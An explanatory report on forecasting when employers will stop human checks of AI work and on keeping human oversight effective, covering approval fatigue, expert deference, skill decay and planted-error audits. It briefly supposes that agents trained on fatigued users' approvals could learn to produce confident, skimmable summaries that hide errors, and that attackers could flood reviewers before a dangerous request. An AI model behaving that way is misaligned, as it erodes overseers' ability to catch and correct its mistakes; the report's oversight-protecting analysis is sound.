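A survey of randomly chosen processes would show how quickly people have stopped checking AI's work so far. To predict when they will stop doing a particular check, a forecaster needs to know how reliable AI is at the work today, how fast it is improving, how reliable it has to become, and how long employers and legislators will take to respond. The procedure has six steps:

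1. Define an event that someone could observe. Nobody can test "AI takes over compliance", but they can test "by the end of 2030, at least half of large US banks close most money-laundering alerts without a person reading the case".
2. Set the success threshold, the reliability at which dropping the check starts to pay. For an intermediate check, it comes from comparing the human time that different chains need. For a final check, it depends on the cost of an error.
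3. Estimate AI's success rate today and how fast it is rising.
4. Add the adoption delay, the time between the date when dropping the check would pay and the date when employers drop it.
5. Add the legal delay, any further time before the law allows it.
6. Report a range, with the assumptions behind each end.

### Success rates on thousands of tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected the most useful data for the third step. They started with O*NET tasks that, according to GPT-4, AI could speed up by at least 10 percent, and had GPT-5 write short, self-contained examples of each. They gave each example to five of 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager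 would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings.

Raters found 60 percent of the AI's answers acceptable. They judged 50 percent to be at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent to be better. The acceptance rate fell only slightly for longer tasks, from 60 to about 53 percent if a task took a person ten times as long.

The table gives the success rates of the best models in each period, calculated from the study's fitted curve. The last column extends the trend and is not a measurement.

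| Time a person needs | Spring 2024 | Summer 2025 | December 2026, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 72% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 54% | 67% | 77% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 75% |

The curve measures progress in log-odds, the natural logarithm of q ÷ (1 − q), where q is the success rate. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mean success rates of 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99.3 percent, so the same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points as AI gets closer to perfect. The best models' log-odds rose by 0.41 a year.

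Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Progress sounds much faster by this measure because success depends so little on task length that a small improvement makes AI as successful on far longer tasks as it used to be on short ones. The figure is also unstable. In an April version of the study, with less than a third as many ratings, the doubling time was 3.8 months, although the yearly gain in success rates was almost the same. Forecasters should therefore use the log-odds of success rather than the doubling time.

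Each example came with all the necessary information, which an AI system in a real office might not have. But the models could write only 700 words and couldn't open files or use software, as agents now can. The study also doesn't report evaluation tasks separately, so using its trend for oversight means assuming that AI improves as fast at checking work as at producing it.

### What METR's tests add

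METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about a full work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

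Success depends much more on task length for METR's tasks than for the office tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's earlier data that making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08, four times the drop in their own data. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If the relationship still holds, AI's log-odds of success on a METR task of fixed length are therefore rising by about 1.1 a year, compared with 0.41 for the office tasks.

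Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and that models did worse on the ones that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is closer to a reviewer's work than programming is.

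The trend may also have sped up since Mertens and colleagues collected their AI answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

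METR's baseline covers nearly the same period as the office-task trend, so a forecaster can multiply the two. A doubling raises 0.41 a year to about 0.8, and the full range is 0.45 to 1.2. The upper half of that range seems reasonable for programming. For checks that need judgement, 0.4 to 0.8 is safer, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers.

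Today's success rate is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a METR researcher's January prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

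An average can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office should therefore measure q separately for each kind of case.

The result also depends on the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. An employer with a similar standard would measure a lower q than one that accepts minimally sufficient work.

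### A worked example

In the office that drafts, reviews and finalises documents, suppose q is 0.5 for each step today and its log-odds rise by 1 a year. Human review becomes uneconomic once q reaches about 0.64. That takes about 0.6 years, because the log-odds have to rise from 0 to 0.56.

If an uncaught error costs 100 times as much as a check, the final check stops being worth its cost once the success rate for the whole document reaches 0.99. That requires log-odds of 5.7 at each step, which would take 5.7 years to reach. At half the pace, the review stops being worth its cost after 1.1 years and the final check after 11.4. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured, 0.41 log-odds a year, the figures are 1.4 and 13.9 years.

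The next table varies the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error ÷ cost of a check | Required success rate for the document | Years at 1 a year | Years at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 10.3 | 20.6 |

Each tenfold increase in the cost of an error adds about 2.3 years at the faster pace and 4.6 at the slower one. An estimate of that cost that is wrong by a factor of two changes the date by less than a year at the faster pace, so a rough estimate is good enough for a first forecast.

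These are only the dates when dropping a human check would become worthwhile. There seem to be no measurements of how long employers then take to drop it, and the known cases of automation vary widely in speed. OpenAI moved most of its internal use of the Codex app to AI review within a month, while AT&T took 59 years from introducing its first dial telephones to replacing its last local operators. Mertens and colleagues note that giving AI the information it needs can be difficult, costly or subject to regulation, and that the cost of implementing AI could discourage smaller firms in particular.

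If the office takes one to three years to act, it will drop the human review between mid-2028 and early 2031, and the final check between 2033 and 2041. Adoption delay makes up most of the time before the review is dropped, so a forecaster should look at how quickly similar offices have changed their procedures. The estimate of AI's progress matters more for the final check, because most of that wait is for AI to improve.

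A legal delay matters only if it outlasts the other two. A law that requires a human final check until 2032 changes nothing for an office that would have kept the check until 2033 anyway. But if legislators wait until offices are ready and then take four years to change the law, the range becomes 2037 to 2045.

### Forecasts for three roles

The same steps can give dates for real jobs, although most of the inputs are assumptions. Mertens and colleagues found acceptance rates of 55.6 percent for both computing jobs and business and financial jobs, and 67.9 percent for production jobs. These averages include small and old models. Extending the trend to December 2026 would put the best models at about 77 percent in the first two groups. The table uses 60 to 80 percent, because real offices provide less complete information and some agents have better tools. The production figure covers only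 written tasks, which are weak evidence of how well a model could judge staff on a factory floor, so the table assumes a lower rate for the supervisor.

| | Code reviewer | Financial compliance officer | First-line production supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Most of an employer's code changes go live without a person reading them | A bank decides most suspicious-transaction cases without a person reading the case or the report | A factory rates most workers' performance without a person judging them or confirming AI's rating |
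| Success rate today | 60–80% | 60–80% | 30–60% |
| Threshold | 90–99% | 99–99.9% | 95–99% |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.8–1.2 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Adoption delay | 0.5–2 years | 1–3 years | 3–10 years |
| Legal delay | None | 0–3 years | 0–2 years |

The code reviewer has the lowest threshold because programmers can test code and undo most mistakes. A bank that misses money laundering may face a large fine, so its threshold is higher. The supervisor has the longest adoption delay because many other tasks depend on performance ratings.

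The number of years until the event is:

(log-odds of the threshold − log-odds today) ÷ yearly gain + delays

For the code reviewer's earliest date, the calculation is (2.20 − 1.39) ÷ 1.2 + 0.5, or about 1.2 years. The "middle" column uses the midpoint of each range, taken after success rates and thresholds are converted to log-odds.

| Role | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
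| Financial compliance officer | 2031 | 2038 | 2049 |
| First-line production supervisor | 2033 | 2041 | 2052 |

The earliest and latest dates are both unlikely because each requires all the assumptions to err in the same direction. A forecaster could draw every input at random from its range a few thousand times and report the middle 80 percent of the resulting dates. Under these assumptions, the code reviewer's check will probably disappear first, but the ranges for the other two overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

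The compliance officer could stop deciding whether to report suspicious transactions much sooner. In the earlier example, it became cheaper to let AI make that decision once q exceeded about 0.57, with a person still reading the finished report. AI may already be above that level. If so, and if adoption takes one to three years, banks would hand over the decision between late 2027 and late 2029, unless examiners insist that a person make it. Officers could then spend a decade reading finished reports while AI decides when to report.

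### How published forecasts compare

If the trend they found continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. By 2035, it could produce work of average human quality almost every time. They consider these estimates an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving as fast.

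Other forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The project's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029.

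The main disagreement is whether AI's contribution to AI research will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers at Anthropic must already be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. If better AI then speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

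Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and the tenfold estimate very uncertain. The multiplication also relies on a simple model in which labour and experiments matter about equally. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A forecaster can't rule out a slowdown or a much steeper rise, but a constant yearly gain in log-odds allows for neither.

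The fast scenario therefore needs a separate set of dates. If AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, including checking, by the end of 2027, a human check will catch few errors that AI would miss, and the timing will depend almost entirely on delays from adoption and the law. With the delays assumed above, the code reviewer's event would happen between mid-2028 and 2030, the compliance officer's between 2029 and 2034, and the production supervisor's between 2031 and 2040.

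Forecasts of AI's abilities leave out these delays. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model, includes some of them by simulating how investment in computing power leads to automation and how costly it is to expand capacity quickly. But its results depend on inputs the user chooses. It also treats work as a simple set of tasks that AI gradually takes over, so it can't show that a human review will disappear early because AI does the steps before and after it.

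### Common errors

A high exposure score, or even a high success rate, does not imply an early date. AI did better on written tasks in production jobs than in computing jobs, but the production supervisor comes last in the forecasts. The score leaves out how reliable AI has to be, how much of the job is physical, and how many other tasks the employer would have to change.

Assuming a smooth trend near very high reliability is even riskier. By summer 2025, the best models in the study by Mertens and colleagues reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about five minutes or less, so a date for 99 percent depends on the assumed shape of the curve far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

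The dates also depend on how the data are extrapolated. Mertens and colleagues estimate that AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the rate starts at 50 percent and halves every 2.5 years, the document office's human review becomes uneconomic after 1.1 years and its final check after 18. The log-odds trend gave 1.4 and 13.9 years, so the choice of curve hardly changes the first date but moves the second by about four years. Progress could also stop short of the threshold. If 2 percent of licence applications lack information essential for a correct decision, better AI alone can't raise the success rate above 98 percent.

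Forecasters also go wrong when they treat roles as independent. Suppose each of the three checks has a 30 percent chance of disappearing early. If the chances were independent, the probability of all three disappearing early would be less than 3 percent. If faster AI progress were the only cause and affected all three equally, it would be 30 percent. One role can also affect another directly. Once AI reviews code reliably, banks can build compliance software more cheaply, which shortens their adoption delay. A scandal over unchecked AI decisions at one bank could lengthen the legal delay for all banks. A forecaster should therefore choose one pace of AI progress for each scenario and use it to date every role, adjusting for how easy each kind of work is to verify.

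## Keeping human oversight meaningful

A forecast of when people will stop doing a check doesn't show when the check will stop finding errors, which may be much earlier. For example, an officer may still be employed to sign every decision but confirm 200 AI recommendations a day after only a glance at each. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

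### Four conditions

Oversight is meaningful if the person doing it can find an error and act on it. That takes knowledge, time, information and authority, and a lack of any one of them is enough to make the check fail. More output and longer chains of AI steps weaken all four:

| Condition | What a licensing officer needs | When volume rises | When chains get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Experience of judging applications | Officers practise confirming verdicts instead of reaching them | AI does the steps that taught officers what a bad application looks like |
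| Time | Enough minutes to read the file | Each file gets fewer minutes | One check has to catch the errors of every step |
| Information | The original records as well as AI's summary | Officers read only the summary | Evidence that AI left out early on never reaches the officer |
| Authority | The power to reject AI's recommendation without a penalty | Each rejection adds to the backlog, so managers discourage it | A rejection means redoing the whole chain, and may come too late to undo some actions |

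Suppose an officer has six hours a day for reading files. If the number of files rises from 24 to 72, the time for each falls from 15 minutes to 5. Suppose also that AI makes an error in 2 percent of steps. Lengthening the chain from three steps to ten raises the share of outputs containing an error from about 6 percent to about 18 percent, so the same number of files contains three times as many flawed outputs, and the officer has more steps to check in each file. Many organisations depend on this kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, in which 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation and 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

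Authority also depends on what the software lets people do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's system for building agents can let a person approve or reject a proposed action, or return control to them so they can change it. Responsibility must be clear too. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

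### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve an AI agent's actions hundreds of times tend to stop reading the requests, which is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats this as part of a wider problem in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to police the agent while also wanting it to finish the task. It produces plans and actions faster than they can read them, and because they do less of the work themselves, they gradually lose the skill to judge it. Developers may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents could learn to write more of them, which would make errors harder to spot. The paper is a position paper that relies on other people's evidence, and it presents this effect of training only as a possibility.

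When Anthropic compared human testers with its AI classifier, the testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, according to the website Hyrax. The share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore made the testers much worse, but even at the start they missed about five in six dangerous commands.

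Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But Hyrax reports that they reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. This may be because plans are less frequent and easier to understand than commands, or because a plan is more likely to differ from what the user wants.

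*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, five of them dangerous. If it asks for approval of the 30 riskiest, including four of the dangerous ones, an alert reviewer might stop three. If it asks for approval of all 300, a tired reviewer might stop only two. Attackers could exploit this by flooding reviewers with harmless requests before a dangerous one.

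People can have reasons other than fatigue for checking an AI's work lightly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. This is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. But some kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so a log full of prompts and approvals doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing the agent.

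### Why experts leave errors in place

Experts can fail to correct an obvious error even when they have only one piece of work to review. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. In one version of the exercise, four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the other, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher one version, and told them that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average:

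| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers found that the gap for harsh marks was 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger with the AI label. The difference for lenient marks could be due to chance.

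The label mattered less than the teachers' general failure to correct the mark. They had a list of which answers were right and wrong, so the fair mark was easy to work out, yet their marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. They had little reason to try hard, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity and no real student was affected. When people check real work, more is at stake, but the errors are usually harder to see.

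It is unclear why teachers deferred more to harsh AI marks. Goulas and colleagues' analysis suggests the reason was the AI's perceived competence, but teachers rated its ability below a colleague's on average, and they gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

People can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which seeing AI's predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, which is the same double counting that Amin and colleagues assume in their model. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them perform worse.

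Warnings may help people notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 percent of participants who had received a warning said they had noticed errors by the AI, compared with 81.6 percent of those who hadn't. These figures are self-reported, so they don't show how many errors participants caught. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites earlier research in which training and instructions didn't stop people from following incorrect automated advice.

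### The supply of future overseers

Experts may lose skill soon after AI takes over their routine work. In a colonoscopy study cited by Gan and Gan, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI detection was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Differences in patients or effort could explain part of the drop. Participants in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also became less confident that they could verify answers to simple problems, though their ability may not have declined.

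An organisation might knowingly let its reviewers' skills decline. In Gan and Gan's model, human practice is worth less while a good automated checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. The table shows the share of errors found in a simulation:

| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
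| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, but they show why a reviewer who performs well with AI may be a poor backup. Retraining closes most of the gap, but too late for the first cases. The organisation could reduce the damage by having reviewers hold back more of the doubtful cases. If they accept wrongly flagging 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of errors when the better checker first fails.

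The supply of new experts would fall more slowly. If people learn to judge work by doing it, automating junior work reduces the number of experts only once the missing juniors would have become senior. In Gan's illustration, 3.3 percent of senior evaluators leave each year. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators, employers permanently halve junior hiring in 2026, and juniors take ten years to become senior. The number of senior evaluators stays at 1,000 until 2036, then falls gradually towards 500, reaching about 750 in 2057.

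This profession would still have about 970 senior evaluators in 2038, the middle date in the forecast for the compliance officer's check. A shortage caused by less junior hiring would therefore matter most for checks that people still do decades from now. Fading skills among today's experts are a more immediate problem.

Too little time has passed to test Gan's prediction, and the evidence that junior hiring has fallen is mixed. Gan cites a study in which junior employment fell by about 9 percent within six quarters at firms that advertised jobs integrating generative AI into their work, relative to other firms. In another study Gan cites, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for remote work. Gan's own comparison of younger and older workers found no effect, but it left out people who never got a job in the occupation.

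Even if junior work disappears, training could replace the practice it provided. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could generate realistic cases and drills with rapid feedback. A trainee might then see more forged documents in a month than an officer normally sees in years. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But simulated cases may not cover the full range of real ones, and employers would have to pay for training that junior work used to provide as a by-product. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some trainees to simulations and others to ordinary work, and later asking both groups to judge new cases without AI.

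### When is a human review worth its cost?

In the example of the office that drafts, reviews and finalises documents, keeping the human review adds 6.4 minutes per document when AI's success probability at each step (q) is 0.9. For 10,000 documents a year, that is about 1,070 hours, or $64,000 at $60 an hour.

If each check of AI's work misses one flawed version in ten, keeping the review lowers the share of flawed documents from about 3.6 percent to at most 2.2 percent. That prevents at least 140 flawed documents a year, at a cost of up to about $460 each. The review is worth paying for if a flawed document does more than $460 of harm, including harm to people outside the office. If the reviewer also catches half of the flawed drafts that the first check missed, the break-even point falls to about $330.

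People should also keep checking actions that nobody can undo and errors that nobody is likely to report, such as a licence granted to an unsafe driver. Human checks are especially useful when people know something the AI doesn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists more context about a case improved their performance, even though giving them AI predictions did not. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* decides what to check based on who is affected. He lets AI approve the actions in his own coding but reviews work that involves other teams himself.

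### Making the remaining checks work

An office that has 500 hours a year to check 10,000 AI outputs can spend 3 minutes on each, or 30 minutes on each of 1,000 chosen at random. Sampling leaves 90 percent of outputs unchecked, so it is unsuitable where a single error could be disastrous, but it lets the office estimate how often AI fails. If reviewers find 20 errors in the sample, the overall error rate is probably between 1.3 and 3.1 percent. A sensible compromise is to review every high-risk output and a random sample of the rest, because AI may misjudge which outputs are risky.

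How much human review an AI system needs depends on more than its average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6 percent of one system's outputs and 39.2 percent of the other's.

The office also needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the AI's output and giving reviewers who miss too many a break, different work or retraining. Planted errors might also make the work less monotonous. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the AI expert Patrick Hall warns that "your brain will tune out" if you never find anything wrong.

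A few planted errors aren't enough to judge one reviewer. Someone who finds 16 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from 58 to 92 percent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent. The test should also include sound work, since a reviewer who rejected everything would find every error. Before the output is released, someone also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed.

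To keep their skills, reviewers could judge one case in twenty without AI. US rules set a similar minimum for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Gan and Gan suggest basing the minimum for reviewers on how well they detect errors without AI, instead of on hours. Another option is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see AI's. This gives them practice on every case and makes AI's answer less likely to influence them, but it saves less time.

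Limiting how many files each reviewer checks can prevent fatigue. The office could record what share of planted errors reviewers find as the day goes on. If they find 90 percent in the first 40 files, 82 percent in the next 20 and 65 percent after that, a target of 80 percent implies a limit of 60 files a day. The office then has to hire more reviewers or let the remaining files wait, because releasing them unchecked would let their errors through.

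Reviewers also need to be free to reject AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody approve work they benefit from, and that employers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

### Warning signs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can overwhelm human oversight long before a visible failure. An organisation should therefore start measuring its checks before anything goes wrong. The first four signs in the table are based on Mitchell and colleagues' proposals. Most have a possible harmless explanation:

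| Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter, but the approval rate stays the same | AI's output is easier to read |
| Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | Software highlights the important parts |
| Reviewers disagree with AI less often | AI has improved |
| Reviewers stop asking for more evidence when the stakes are high | AI now supplies it from the start |
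| Reviewers miss more planted errors | The planted errors have become harder to find |
| Reviewers do worse on tests without AI | The test cases have become harder |
| Each reviewer approves more outputs per hour | More of the cases are simple |

Looking at several signs together makes it easier to tell why reviewers are rejecting fewer of an AI's recommendations. Suppose the rejection rate falls from 8 percent to 2 percent. If reviewers still find 90 percent of planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if they find only half, they have probably stopped looking carefully.

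Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures become less useful when people start working towards them. For example, a reviewer could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Checks that use planted errors are harder to fake because the reviewer has to find the errors.

### The case for an AI check with human appeal

If human review fails so easily, it might be better to have a good AI system check every decision and let people appeal to a human. In Anthropic's comparison, the AI classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radiology. Unless radiologists learn to use AI's predictions better, it is best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to AI, and rarely to a radiologist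 assisted by AI.

An example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 licensing decisions, wrongly approving 200 applicants and wrongly refusing 100. A nominal human review catches 10 percent of these errors, a separate AI check catches 80 percent, and a careful human review catches 90 percent. In each case, half of the applicants still wrongly refused after the check win on appeal.

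| Check | Wrong approvals left | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal human review | 180 | 45 |
| AI check | 40 | 10 |
| Careful human review | 20 | 5 |

The AI check leaves 50 errors, compared with 225 after nominal human review. Careful human review leaves 25, but at 15 minutes per decision it takes 2,500 hours, or 100 hours for each additional error it prevents compared with the AI check. That may be worthwhile if the errors put lives at risk, but not if they are minor and easy to correct.

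The advantage shrinks if the AI check shares the blind spots of the AI that made the decisions. If it catches only half of the errors, 125 remain. Appeals don't correct wrong approvals, so people would still need to examine a random sample of approvals. The people who decide appeals need the same knowledge, time, information and authority as any other overseer.

Appeal reviewers may also defer to AI in exactly the cases that reach them. Applicants mostly appeal decisions that are too harsh, and the Greek teachers were less willing to correct a harsh mark when they thought it came from AI. The office should therefore have reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. If it does this and also checks a sample of approvals, an AI check that performs well in tests is better than a human review that rarely finds planted errors.
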